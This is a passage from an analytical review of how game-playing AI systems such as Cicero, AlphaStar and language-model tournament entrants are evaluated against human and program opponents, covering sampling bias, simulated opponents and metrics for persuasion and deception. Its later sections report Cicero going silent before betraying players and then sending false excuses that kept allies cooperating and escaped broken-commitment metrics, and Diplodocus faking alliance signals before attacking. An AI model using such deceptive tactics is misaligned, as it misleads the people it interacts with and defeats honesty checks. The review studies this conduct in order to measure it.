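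These results put AlphaStar above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. That comparison is much more informative than a rank among 83, because the ladder players' ranks were already based on games against each other before the experiment. The opt-in could have biased the result, since the people who refused may have been stronger or weaker than the rest, but most players agreed to take part, which limits the possible bias.

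Keeping AlphaStar anonymous was harder. DeepMind had to stop testing an earlier version after 50 games, while its rating was still climbing, because its anonymity had been compromised. For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that testing under these conditions did not directly measure whether people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. A huge pool of opponents makes it easier to measure a program's strength against strangers, but it also means few people play the program often enough to find its weaknesses.

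### Where the players come from

Players in a hobby league know the game and care about winning, but such communities are small, so the same people keep turning up. Bakhtin and colleagues recruited players for their no-press tournament from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. They paid by the hour instead of offering prizes so that players would have less reason to collude. The 62 participants played about 19 games each on average, and 39 of them played at least five. Cicero's opponents averaged about three games with it, but the no-press tournament was five times as long, so pay can't explain all of the difference. Hourly pay probably helps with attendance, but it leaves pride as the main reason to play well.

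Students are easier to find and usually less experienced, and one Diplomacy study shows how much experience can matter. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) turned Cicero into an adviser that suggested moves and messages to human players. The study included 12 games and 41 people. The novices, who had never played Diplomacy, came from university board-game clubs, while the veterans came from webDiplomacy, Backstabbr (a similar site) and in-person tournaments.

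Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves, and veterans accepted 6.4%. For messages, the figures were 6.3% and 3.4%. A researcher who measured Cicero's influence by how often players accepted its suggested moves would get a result about five times as high from the university clubs as from the veterans, using the same program.

However, novices often accepted moves they would have made anyway, since their own plans at the start of a turn already matched 80% of the suggested moves on average. The thousands of suggestions also went to only 41 people, so a few trusting or stubborn players could have shifted the percentages. Even so, a fivefold gap is hard to dismiss. Gu and colleagues also found that novices with both kinds of advice did about as well as veterans. The effective strength of a pool therefore depends on what help its members are getting, which is a problem for any online game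 where the organisers can't see what else is on a player's screen.

Some recruitment methods bring in people with no connection to the game. Jones and Bergen used students and paid online workers for their Turing tests, and the public chat game "Human or Not?" took whoever visited the website. This works for a short conversation that needs no training, but it would work badly for Diplomacy, where newcomers have to learn the rules before anyone can measure their strategy. The incentives differ too. Online workers usually get paid for finishing, so they have a reason to stay but little reason to win. Visitors to a free website can leave at any time, so those who play many rounds presumably enjoy the game or think they are good at it. If a few of them play hundreds of rounds, an average over rounds mostly reflects their results.

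### What better designs cost

Random seating deals with some of the luck in matching. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* found that playing as France was worth 2.8 more supply centres than playing as Russia, the median country. Over 40 games with random seats, such advantages largely cancel out. A program that happened to play France eight times instead of six would gain less than 0.2 centres per game on average. For someone who plays once, the draw can decide the result, which is another reason to distrust one-game records. Random seating mainly burdens the players, who can't choose their opponents and may end up in lopsided games. It also requires enough people to be online at the same time.

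Setting the number of games in advance prevents people from leaving after a bad result and researchers from ending a study after a good one. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) applied this strictly. The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention played 35 games against each of three programs, five with each country, always against six copies of the same program. They averaged 39.1% against the oldest program, 22.5% against an improved one and 5.7% against one that also searched ahead. They faced the programs in that order, so they had the most practice when they scored lowest. The design prevents dropouts and balances the luck of country assignment, but it requires players to commit to many games. The study had only two players, both experts, and its results may not hold for other experts.

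Fixed reference opponents solve the problem of drift. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates new programs against frozen copies of competition ladders, whose ratings never change, so programs tested months apart can be compared directly. It also adds one imaginary draw against the average opponent so that a perfect record doesn't produce an infinite rating. But the paper warns that first place on a frozen ladder doesn't mean the program beat the human leader head to head. The programs also received feedback from these same opponents while they were being improved, so their ratings may not hold against new ones. Live mixed games have a more basic difficulty because people can't be frozen. The reference opponents have to be either programs, which defeats the purpose of inviting people, or a standing panel of people, who will learn between tests.

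Reporting dropouts is the easiest of these remedies. Researchers would publish how many people signed up, started, finished and came back, with the scores at each stage. However, someone would have to keep track of people who never played with the program, and in a small community, players may be recognisable from their records even without names. For the Cicero league, a list of everyone's games, including those without Cicero, would show whether the 37 people who played with it once had left the league or were still playing in other games.

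## What tests against other programs miss

Recruiting people is slow, and people learn between tests, so researchers often test a program against other programs instead. Besides the league, the Cicero team ran several thousand simulated games between versions of Cicero and simpler programs, so we can directly compare its results against people with its results against programs.

The same group's earlier self-play program, DORA, was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy but did poorly in the full game among programs that had learned from human games. Those programs only imitated people, however, and Cicero's simulated games suggest that results against imitations can be badly misleading.

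### More messages, higher scores

In each simulated matchup, one program played against six copies of another. It played 40 games as each of the seven countries, or 280 in all. The six copies were either of Cicero or of an "imitation agent", which predicted the moves a highly rated human player would make and played them, without searching for better ones. The imitation agent chose what to talk about in the same way.

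| Single player | Average score against six imitation agents | Average score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero, silent but still reading messages | 13.7% | – |
| Cicero, silent and ignoring messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

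A program playing six copies of itself must average an equal share, 14.3%. Most of the other figures have standard errors of one to two points. Sending more messages raised Cicero's score against the imitation agents by about seven standard errors. Against six Ciceros, the gain was 1.4 points, little more than one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

The content of Cicero's messages hardly seemed to matter to its results against the imitation agents. Cicero did slightly better without intents, the planned moves that normally guide each message. That version also had all its filters switched off, so it isn't a clean test of the intents, but switching off only the filters for nonsense had much the same effect, with a score of 35.8%. Brown and colleagues explain that Cicero could send more messages when nothing blocked them. Expert players, however, had rated messages written with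 intents as clearly better. A developer who tuned Cicero to beat imitation agents would have removed the parts that kept it from sending nonsense.

The imitation agents had learned from human games, in which players who send each other many friendly messages also tend to treat each other well. Among people, a shared interest may well produce both. The agents had learned only that the two go together, so receiving many friendly messages was enough to make them friendly. An imitation model made the same mistake when it treated Russia's thanks as evidence that England had agreed to something. Cicero's planner also takes into account what each player stands to gain, which probably explains why such messages had so little effect on it.

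The same quirk appeared with silent opponents. One version of the program had outscored nearly everyone in the no-press tournament with people, but it averaged only 11.3% against six imitation agents.

With the more talkative setting, which it used in the league, Cicero scored 50.4% against imitation agents, 25.8% against people and 15.7% against copies of itself. The simulated games used the league's format and also ended in 1908, so the opponents are the most obvious reason for the difference. The imitation agents were the closest available substitute for people, but Cicero's score against them was about twice its score against people. Researchers could not have predicted from the simulations alone where between 16% and 50% the human result would fall.

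Nobody entered a version of Cicero that sent fewer messages in the league, so we don't know how much the extra messages helped with people. Brown and colleagues say that many more tests with people would have been impractical. They also warn that games against imitation agents may be unreliable for judging changes to the dialogue.

Changing the opponents can reverse which of two designs looks better. The team compared two ways for a program to learn how promising a position is. One assumed that players coordinate their moves as if they had talked in private, and the other assumed that everyone acts independently. Against six programs that coordinated, the first scored 55% and the second 47%. Among programs that acted independently, the first scored 22% and the second 26%. Because these results conflicted, the choice between the two depended on knowing something about people. The team used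 the first in Cicero because people who can talk do coordinate.

### Tournaments between language models

Language models can play a game from a written description of the rules, which has made large program-only tournaments much easier to run. The MINDGAMES arena (unrelated to the MindGames persuasion task) included Mafia, the word game Codenames, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma with chat, and Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops between battlefields. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which leading models play chess, two-player poker and eight-player Werewolf. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tests ten models on 22 games, from rock-paper-scissors to Werewolf. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) presents AmongUs-X, a text version of the video game Among Us, in which impostors on a spaceship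 try to kill the crew without getting voted out.

| Source | Players | Size | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MINDGAMES* | 944 programs | 29,571 games | Skill rating for each game |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | 10 models per game | 40 chess games and 20,000 poker hands per pair; 31,472 Werewolf games | Chess rating, poker winnings, Werewolf rating adjusted for roles |
| He and colleagues | 10 models | 4,588 games | Ratings by game and by side |
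| Mirakhor | 21 models | 8,718 games | Ratings from wins, plus players' stated beliefs |

These tournaments are far larger than any live mixed game, but their results show several ways to win without much social skill.

A program can rank highly against other programs because its opponents fail. In the *MINDGAMES* contest for small models, the top-ranked Mafia program made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. In 61 games, an opponent's error ended the game. Mafia games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to twelve, which left little time to deceive anyone or detect deception. The organisers conclude that the Mafia ranking mostly reflected which programs survived other programs' failures. People using an ordinary game website can rarely submit an illegal move, so most of this advantage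 would probably disappear against them.

The organisers suggest a useful check for other tournaments. A ranking reflects robustness more than strategy if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical breakdown comes before a game reaches half its expected length. The Prisoner's Dilemma results passed this check, partly because the programs played the game well and partly because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate". The organisers claim at most that the programs have partial abilities that show up in some games, and they say the high error rates rule out strong claims about social reasoning in general.

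### Winning without deceiving anyone

A program can also win a game of deception without deceiving anyone. Mirakhor tested for this by asking the models what they believed. Before and after each discussion, every surviving player gave a probability that each other player was an impostor. If bⱼ(i) is crewmate j's probability that player i is an impostor, the impostor's "deceptive efficacy" is

ΔSᵢ = average over crewmates j of [bⱼ(i) before − bⱼ(i) after]

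The impostor's score is positive if the discussion made the crew less suspicious of the impostor, and negative if it made them more suspicious. For example, if three crewmates' suspicion rises from 40%, 30% and 20% to 50%, 40% and 30%, the score is −0.10.

When each model played both sides, all 21 models had negative averages, ranging from −0.167 to −0.005. The typical impostor would have done better without the meeting. The models still won between 13% and 60% of their games as impostors. Win rates depended heavily on the number of impostors. One impostor among five players won 6.5% of games, while two among six won 54%.

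Mirakhor then had different models play each other and rated each separately as crew and as impostor, based on wins. Crew ratings correlated strongly (0.81) with how accurately a model identified impostors. Impostor ratings correlated only weakly (0.22) with deceptive efficacy, and somewhat more strongly (0.47) with a measure that combined survival and kills. Two rating systems that were more sophisticated did no better at measuring deception.

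With 20 models in this comparison, a correlation of 0.22 is consistent with no relationship or a fairly strong one, and the gap between 0.22 and 0.47 could be due to chance. If nearly every model is a poor deceiver, there is also little variation in deception for a rating to reflect. The experiment does show that an impostor can win without lowering anyone's suspicion, but it doesn't settle whether ratings would reflect deception among skilled liars.

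Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise found that impostors in 1,100 games of Among Us between language models mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but doing so rarely improved their win rate.

Both studies measured how language models deceive each other. A person might be easier to fool, or might notice evasions that a model accepts. The software in AmongUs-X rejected messages that contradicted a player's recorded movements, which may have ruled out some lies that a human impostor would tell. Mirakhor lists games between people and models as an important next step.

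### Rankings that depend on the field

Game Arena's main result is that the order of the models changes with the game, and its samples are large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in chess and Werewolf but lost about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands at poker. GPT-5.2 won about 47 per 100 hands but came fourth in chess. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calibrated the chess ratings against the engine Stockfish. They list scheduling, models that companies retire, the range of games and the lack of a combined rating as limitations, but not the absence of human players.

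He and colleagues found even sharper reversals. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the worst overall, came first in Sheriff of Nottingham, a game in which merchants smuggle goods past a sheriff and may offer a bribe. Among these models, 85% of the bags that came with a bribe contained contraband, compared with 29% of the others. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of bribed bags, while GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% and usually took the bribe. On average, the sheriff earned more gold by taking a bribe than by inspecting, but the smuggler gained even more, and the player with the most gold wins.

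Qwen3-1.7B's habit worked well against merchants whose bribes revealed dishonest bags. Human merchants may sometimes offer a bribe with an honest bag, which would make the habit less effective. Winning a tournament like this doesn't show whether a model worked out how its opponents behaved or had a habit that happened to suit them.

Thousands of hidden-role games (SocialGym's term for social deduction games) ranked the models much as a written exam would, which also raises doubt about how much these games add. Ratings in them correlated at 0.87 and 0.90 with two static benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and believe, and at 0.76 and 0.81 with two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. General ability probably explains much of this correlation, because the models vary so much in size. The bargaining and trading games produced quite different rankings,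 so they may capture something the exams miss, but those rankings were also less stable.

He et al. say that these correlations don't establish that the abilities transfer to interactions with people, and that how the models compare with human players is still an open question. They also tested mostly small or old models, so stronger ones may not fail in the same ways.

### Models are poor stand-ins for people

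Program-only tournaments would be a better guide to games with people if language models played like people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in rock-paper-scissors, a matrix game, in which a small table gives the payoffs for every combination of moves. The human data came from existing records of 411 people who had each played hundreds of rounds against simple programs, or bots. Four language models then played the same 15 bots with similar instructions. A player who chooses at random wins a third of the rounds on average, but the bots' moves followed predictable patterns, and a player who spotted these could win far more often.

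Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than human players did against bots that followed fixed patterns, probably because they detected the patterns sooner. Human players eventually reached similar win rates overall, but never did much better than chance against the three most complex bots. The three models failed only against the most complex one. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

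Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to describe how the players differed. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a short program to make it better at a task, which here was predicting a player's next move. For each kind of player, they chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often the opponent followed one move with another. If a bot follows rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock 90% of the time, it plays each move about 100 times over 300 rounds. Counting moves then doesn't help predict the next one, but someone who tracks which move follows which can predict it nine times out of ten. The program for GPT 5.1 tracked more history still. All the programs also learned from which moves had worked,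 so people had another way to exploit a bot.

The program that best described people was worse at predicting the language models, and the reverse was also true. Wang and colleagues conclude that leading language models are not proxies for people. They treat the programs as hypotheses about how players decide and point out that an average hides skilled individuals. People and models never played each other in this study, and players could not talk. But if the finding extends to other games, people could take longer than language models to exploit a program's predictable habits, and a program-only tournament would underrate that program.

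The design is also a useful compromise because people and programs face identical opponents, which provides a human baseline without a live mixed game. It works best in games where simple bots are reasonable opponents, which is much less true of negotiation.

### The case for leaving people out

Tests against other programs are faster and more precise than tests against people. Cicero's league produced 40 games in eight weeks, and at that pace the 280 games in a single simulated matchup would have taken over a year. The standard error was about 1.7 points for the 280 games, compared with roughly 4.5 for the league. The team could also test Cicero with one part switched off at a time, which would have been impractical with volunteers.

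Tests against programs allow controls that people would find tedious or would undermine. In Game Arena's poker matches, the models played each sequence of 100 deals twice and swapped seats and cards the second time, so neither could benefit for long from better cards. Unlike a person, a model can start the second run with no memory of the first. The belief questions in AmongUs-X require a probability for every other player before and after each discussion. People who had to answer them would play more slowly and might well play differently.

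Tests against other programs are also easier to repeat. The MINDGAMES organisers released a fixed set of top-ranked programs that rarely make errors and a schedule of 198 games, so a researcher can run a new program against the same opponents years later, with the same balance of roles and seats.

Testing language models against each other also avoids a problem of consent, because no human participants are present for a program to mislead, as it may in a blind trial. This matters most for tests of harmful abilities, because a successful result with people would mean that a program had manipulated someone.

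Playing more games gives a more precise estimate of how a program does against one set of opponents, but it doesn't make those opponents more like people. The added precision can make a misleading number look reliable. The estimate of 50.4% against imitation agents was more than twice as precise as the league result, yet differed from it by almost 25 points.

### Claims that hold without human players

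Some failures are obvious whether the opponents are humans or programs. In the game Chameleon, players who know a secret word have to prove they know it without revealing it to the one player who doesn't, the Chameleon. GPT-4o never used the word as its clue, but it named the word in the discussion that followed in 96% of its games. He et al. note, however, that the instructions didn't warn the models that the Chameleon could read their messages, so the failure may depend on the prompt.

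Program-only results are also informative about tactical strength in two-player zero-sum games, where a player doesn't need allies. Even there, individual matchups are better evidence than totals. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents in the poker tournament, but it came third because it won so heavily against those three. GPT-5.2 beat all nine of its opponents, which is much better evidence that it would beat a new one.

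Claims about a program's design are more credible when they hold against very different opponents. Cicero judges positions with a method it learned through self-play. When the team replaced this method with one learned only from human games, Cicero's score fell from 32.0% to 25.8% against imitation agents and from 14.3% to 8.2% against six Ciceros. The self-play method therefore probably helps against people too. The evidence for sending more messages is weaker, because the benefit appeared against only one of the two groups.

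Games played only by programs can also show that a measure is flawed. If impostors can win these games without making anyone less suspicious, a high win rate against people isn't enough to show deception either.

Claims about persuading people, earning their trust or lowering their suspicion still have to be tested with human players. Simulated games can at most help researchers choose which versions to test, and they can lead to a bad choice. Had the team relied on scores against imitation agents, it would have entered a version of Cicero with no intents and no filters in the league.

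## Separating persuasion from good tactics in Diplomacy

A program can win at Diplomacy by persuading other players or by giving its own units good orders. Cicero's league score doesn't distinguish between the two, because nobody recorded what the other players had planned before they heard from Cicero. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports 24 later games in which researchers did record these plans. Cicero won most of the games, but its suggestions were only about half as likely as a human player's to change someone's plans.

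### Plans made before the conversation

The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Two to four people played in each game and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, for a total of 69 human seats and 99 Cicero seats. A game typically lasted 14 turns, and each turn included ten minutes of negotiation, twice as long as in the league. The researchers told players that a program was taking part but not which countries it controlled.

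Before each round of negotiation, people entered the moves they planned to make, and afterwards they submitted their final orders. The researchers logged Cicero's intents instead. If someone's orders changed to match a suggestion they received during the negotiation, the suggestion may have been the reason.

The players and programs sent 27,665 messages, so the researchers needed software to find the suggestions and promises. They used Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to who does what to whom. Annotators first converted 8,878 passages from older human games into this notation. About half contained no move, and most of the rest left out details such as which unit would move, because both players could see the map. The researchers then trained a parser on these examples. It scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators, up from 22.8 before any training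 on Diplomacy. The parser still makes many mistakes, and every figure for promises and persuasion depends on it.

### Two definitions

Suppose player i promises player j to make move m, and Fᵢ is the set of orders that i finally submits. The promise is a broken commitment if the move isn't among them:

BC(m, Fᵢ) = 1 if m ∉ Fᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a promise. For persuasion, player i suggests move m to player j. If Pⱼ is the set of moves j planned before the conversation and Fⱼ is the set of orders j submitted after it, then

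Per(Pⱼ, m, Fⱼ) = 1 if m ∈ Fⱼ and m ∉ Pⱼ, and 0 otherwise

In the researchers' example, Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, the strait north of Denmark, and plans to move it to the North Sea. England suggests Sweden instead and offers support, and Germany agrees. If Germany then moves to Sweden, the move is in its final orders but wasn't in its plan, so England has persuaded Germany. If Germany attacks the English fleet in Norway, the promised move is missing from its orders, so Germany has broken a commitment. If Germany had planned to go to Sweden all along, England's suggestion would score zero, however well England argued for it.

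The formulas don't account for players' reasons. Germany might switch to Sweden because Russia threatened it, or because it noticed the opportunity itself, and England would still get credit for the switch. In one game, England wrote that it was holding London, marked the message as truthful, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. The researchers count such cases as deception because the listener ends up misled, even if the sender didn't intend to mislead.

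Senders and experts marked mostly different messages as lies. Of 1,611 messages from people, the senders marked 75 as lies and the experts marked 16, but both groups marked only three of the same messages.

### Less persuasive and more reliable

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Messages with a broken commitment | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
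| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Per message, people broke commitments to other people about twice as often as Cicero did. People and Cicero both attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages, but people's attempts to persuade other people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's.

The researchers checked the software against expert judgments on about 4,800 messages. It was right in 81% of the cases it flagged as persuasion (precision) and found 72% of the real cases (recall). It found a similar share of broken commitments, 71%, but only 51% of the ones it flagged were real. In one false alarm, Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia if another player forced it out. The software's parser misread this as a promise to move to Serbia and flagged Italy when it didn't move there.

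The evidence for the broken-commitment check is also limited. The experts found only 28 real cases in the sample, and the software caught 20 of them. It also flagged 19 of the 4,764 innocent messages, or 0.4%. If that false-alarm rate applied equally to everyone, it would account for half of Cicero's 0.8% but only a quarter of the human 1.5%. Correcting for false alarms and missed cases would then put the rates at about 0.5% for Cicero and 1.6% for people, a wider gap than the reported one. But the researchers give no separate error rates for human and Cicero messages. The parser sometimes wrongly infers moves from short replies like "Sure", so a player who often writes them would look less reliable. The gap would disappear if the false-alarm rate for human messages were about three times Cicero's.

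The persuasion gap, 21.1% against 10.9%, is about three standard errors if the attempts are independent. They aren't, since a few stubborn or agreeable players could have received many of the suggestions, but a gap this large is probably real.

However, a success rate per attempt understates the influence of a player who makes many suggestions. Cicero sent people about three times as many messages as they sent each other. With attempts making up 8% of messages, Cicero made roughly 560 attempts to persuade people and succeeded about 60 times, while people made about 180 attempts on each other and succeeded about 40 times. Cicero also held more seats, which gave it more chances to talk to people. Adjusting for that, each person changed each fellow human's plans about 0.27 times per game, and each Cicero changed each human's plans about 0.22 times. These figures are rough, but they suggest that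 Cicero needed more attempts to have nearly as much influence.

### What disclosure may have done to the gap

People may have ignored Cicero's suggestions because they came from a program. Brown and colleagues had kept the league games blind partly to avoid this kind of bias. In the later games, players got better at identifying Cicero as each game went on. With only two to four people in each game, human players also had an obvious reason to team up once they had found each other. In a survey after the games, 52% of respondents disagreed that they could make plans with the AI players, while 31% disagreed when asked about other players in general.

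The results for suggestions made to Cicero are a partial check, because Cicero doesn't try to work out which of its opponents are programs. People persuaded it 8.6% of the time and other copies of Cicero persuaded it 7.0% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. People were clearly more persuasive than Cicero only when the listener was also human.

We would expect this if disclosure lowered Cicero's success rate, but also if people respond to rapport and good explanations that have little effect on Cicero, whose planner gives conversation little weight when choosing its own orders. Comparing how people responded to Cicero when they thought it was human and when they thought it was a program would help separate these explanations. It wouldn't be conclusive, though, because Cicero's less persuasive messages may also be the ones that reveal it is a program.

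Cicero's design may also lower its score under the persuasion formula. It proposes moves that the other player might plausibly make anyway. If the player was already planning the proposed move, Cicero gets no credit, even if its message made them more confident in the plan.

### Twenty wins with most of the seats

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, which the researchers consider strong evidence of superhuman strategy. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats (59%), so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had the same chance of winning. With equal chances, they would win 20 or more games only about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Cicero's win rate per seat was 20%, compared with 6% for people.

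The assignment of countries probably didn't favour Cicero. People played France, the strongest country, 14 times, more than any other, and played England only five times. Cicero finished with more centres on average than people did in all seven countries, by between 0.2 centres as Italy and 6.9 as Austria. The difference for any single country is unreliable because people played each one only about ten times.

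The copies may have helped each other, however. A typical game had four of them, all using the same methods to predict other players. They weren't on the same team, but they may have coordinated more easily with each other than with people. Cicero had no copies to work with in the league, so these 24 games are a poor guide to how often it would win as the only program in the game.

Cicero did much better than people while persuading them less often. This is decent evidence that its advantage came mainly from its orders, though its messages may also have helped.

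### Games in which Cicero talks to itself

The same researchers tested the value of Cicero's messages in 180 games, each played by seven copies of it. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four stayed silent. In 60 games the three wrote freely, and in another 60 the software passed on only their messages about moves. In the last 60, the three sent random messages from old human games, matched to the countries and the year.

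The best condition, messages about moves, yielded 0.2 more centres than random messages, with a 95% interval from 0.5 fewer to 0.9 more. Playing France instead of Russia yielded an advantage 14 times as large, 2.8 centres, which the researchers treat as support for their view that Cicero wins through tactics.

This evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests. The benefit of playing France depends on the map, and a large benefit doesn't make talking any less useful. The interval for messages also includes worthwhile effects, since 0.9 more centres would be an improvement of nearly a fifth on the average player's final count of 34/7, or about 4.9. And the comparison is between meaningful and random messages, so it doesn't measure the benefit of talking over staying silent.

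The biggest problem with the 180 games is that the listeners were all copies of Cicero. The games show that Cicero gains little by talking to copies of itself, but not how much it gains by talking to people. The two could differ, since in Meta's simulated matches, sending more messages barely helped against Cicero but helped a lot against programs that imitated people.

### Supports in the league

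Brown and colleagues have some evidence from the league that conversation helped Cicero. They counted cross-player supports, which are orders to support another player's unit. A support is effective if replacing it with an order to stand still would have changed the outcome, and coordinated if it backs a move the other player actually makes.

The researchers compared the orders Cicero submitted with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had sent a message. They also worked out what Diplodocus, the group's best program for Diplomacy without messages, would have ordered in the same positions.

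| Orders | Cross-player supports given, per game | Effective supports | Coordinated supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero before the turn's messages | 5.775 | 1.100 | 2.075 |
| Cicero after them | 6.875 | 1.475 | 2.600 |
| Diplodocus, ignoring messages | 7.375 | 0.975 | 1.575 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 1.721 | 3.514 |

Over the 40 games, Cicero's effective supports rose from 44 in its starting orders to 59. This closed about 60% of the gap with the human average, but the gap in coordinated supports closed by only a little over a third. Fifteen more effective supports in about 640 turns is not many, but a single support can decide whether a player takes a centre.

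This is evidence of coordination but not necessarily of persuasion. People submitted only one set of orders, so the comparison can change only Cicero's. It measures how much better Cicero's orders fitted with everyone else's after a conversation. If Italy told Cicero where it was going and Cicero decided to support the move, the count would go up even though Italy did all the persuading.

The comparison also leaves out some of what Cicero may have gained by talking. If Cicero persuaded Italy to support an attack that Cicero had already planned, Italy's support would count equally in both rows. Cicero also took conversations from earlier turns into account when choosing its starting orders, so any trust it had built by then is part of the baseline.

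The two studies may therefore be compatible. Cicero could be good at fitting its orders to what people tell it but less good at persuading them to change their own orders.

### Silence, excuses and signals

A search for stated moves misses deception that doesn't involve a promise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, including one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero. According to Zijlstra, Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans, but it stopped writing to a player when it was about to betray or annoy them. He explains that Cicero generated honest messages, but a filter rejected all of them because sending them would hurt Cicero's position.

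On the next turn, Cicero would quite often apologise for not seeing the player's message in time and claim that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well, provided Cicero didn't try it repeatedly on the same person. Players often accepted the excuse and continued to cooperate, while Cicero kept its better position.

The excuse was untrue, but Cicero probably learned it by imitating people, who often write something similar after a silence. It suggests no move, so the persuasion formula would not count it, even though it kept an ally. It also makes no promise, so it can't count as a broken commitment, and Cicero's low rate of broken commitments is therefore weaker evidence of honesty.

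Zijlstra's account is one person's recollection, with no count of how often this happened. It also doesn't fully match the published design, in which the strategic filter discards only the worst few messages. Other filters may have removed the rest.

Another of his stories, about Diplodocus, shows that a program can win someone over without words. In a game without messages, Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, which players usually take as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units when this served no tactical purpose, and he concluded that it wanted an alliance. When he started working with it and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

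Signals like these may be one reason Diplodocus gave the most cross-player supports in the league comparison but had the fewest effective ones. They also make it harder to separate a player's tactical skill from their persuasive skill, because comparing messages with orders would classify this whole episode as tactics.

### Judging an offer by what each side stands to gain

Later work on deception has mostly used records of finished games. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a lie detector that uses Cicero's estimates of how promising a position is. The detector calculates three quantities for a given proposal.

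Suppose Austria offers Italy a joint attack. If Austria keeps its word, Italy can expect a final score of 20% by going along and 15% by following its own plan. The 5-point difference is the "bait". If Italy goes along and Austria betrays it, Italy can expect only 8%, so the "switch" is 20 − 8, or 12 points. By betraying Italy, Austria can expect 25% if Italy goes along and 18% if Italy doesn't, so Austria's "edge" is 7 points. When all three values are high, the offer is attractive to Italy, dangerous if Austria is lying, and profitable for Austria to break. A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message.

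The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of their own messages as lies. It caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm, for a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages. Its precision was 0.095, barely better than the 0.08 expected from choosing messages at random. A stronger language model might do much better.

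The detector's precision was calculated from only 20 flagged messages. In a much larger collection that included Cicero's messages, reviewers confirmed 73% of those it flagged, but they could check only whether the sender's orders matched the proposal. That check detects broken commitments, so it also misses Cicero's silences and excuses.

Many human lies fall in that blind spot too. In the 12 games that supplied the test messages, players marked 842 messages as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted these by keyword and classed only 286, about a third, as lies about moves. The rest included 27 false excuses and 24 cases of withholding information. The detector missed 61 lies in its test, and 41 of those contained no proposal it could analyse.

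### Do players who talk well do better?

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between negotiation and success in about 4,000 games between people. They used a language model to label messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight were associated with gaining supply centres in the same game year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves, at 0.24, followed by building rapport, at 0.20.

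These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. Causation could also run the other way, because a player who is doing well has more neighbours who want to talk. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing eventual winners and losers who had the same number of centres, and the winners still used more of the tactics. But players who used more tactics also wrote much more, so it's hard to tell whether the tactics mattered or just the amount of contact.

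The study also had language models write replies to messages from 1,000 turns of these old games. Nobody answered the replies, so this part measured how closely the models' style resembled people's, not whether anyone would have followed their advice. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) has language models play the full game. In its persuasion test, a model playing Turkey tries to win over six hostile powers by methods such as reasoning, apologising or lying. But another language model, Mistral-Small, plays all six, so the results apply to it and not to people.

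Gu and colleagues came closer to an experiment that separates the effect of messages from that of moves. In their 12 games with people, players received suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither from Cicero, chosen at random each turn. Players gained the most centres with both, and move advice alone had a slight positive effect. Message advice alone was associated with worse results. The effects were small, and a turn without advice meant a loss of about 0.05 centres.

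Random assignment rules out the possibility that better players chose to take more advice. But players rarely sent the suggested messages unchanged, so the experiment mostly tested whether it helps to read Cicero's messages rather than send them. Copies of Cicero won eight of these games. If the 41 human players filled one seat each, Cicero held 43 of the 84 seats and would have won about six games by chance. The eight wins therefore add little to the evidence that it is a stronger player.

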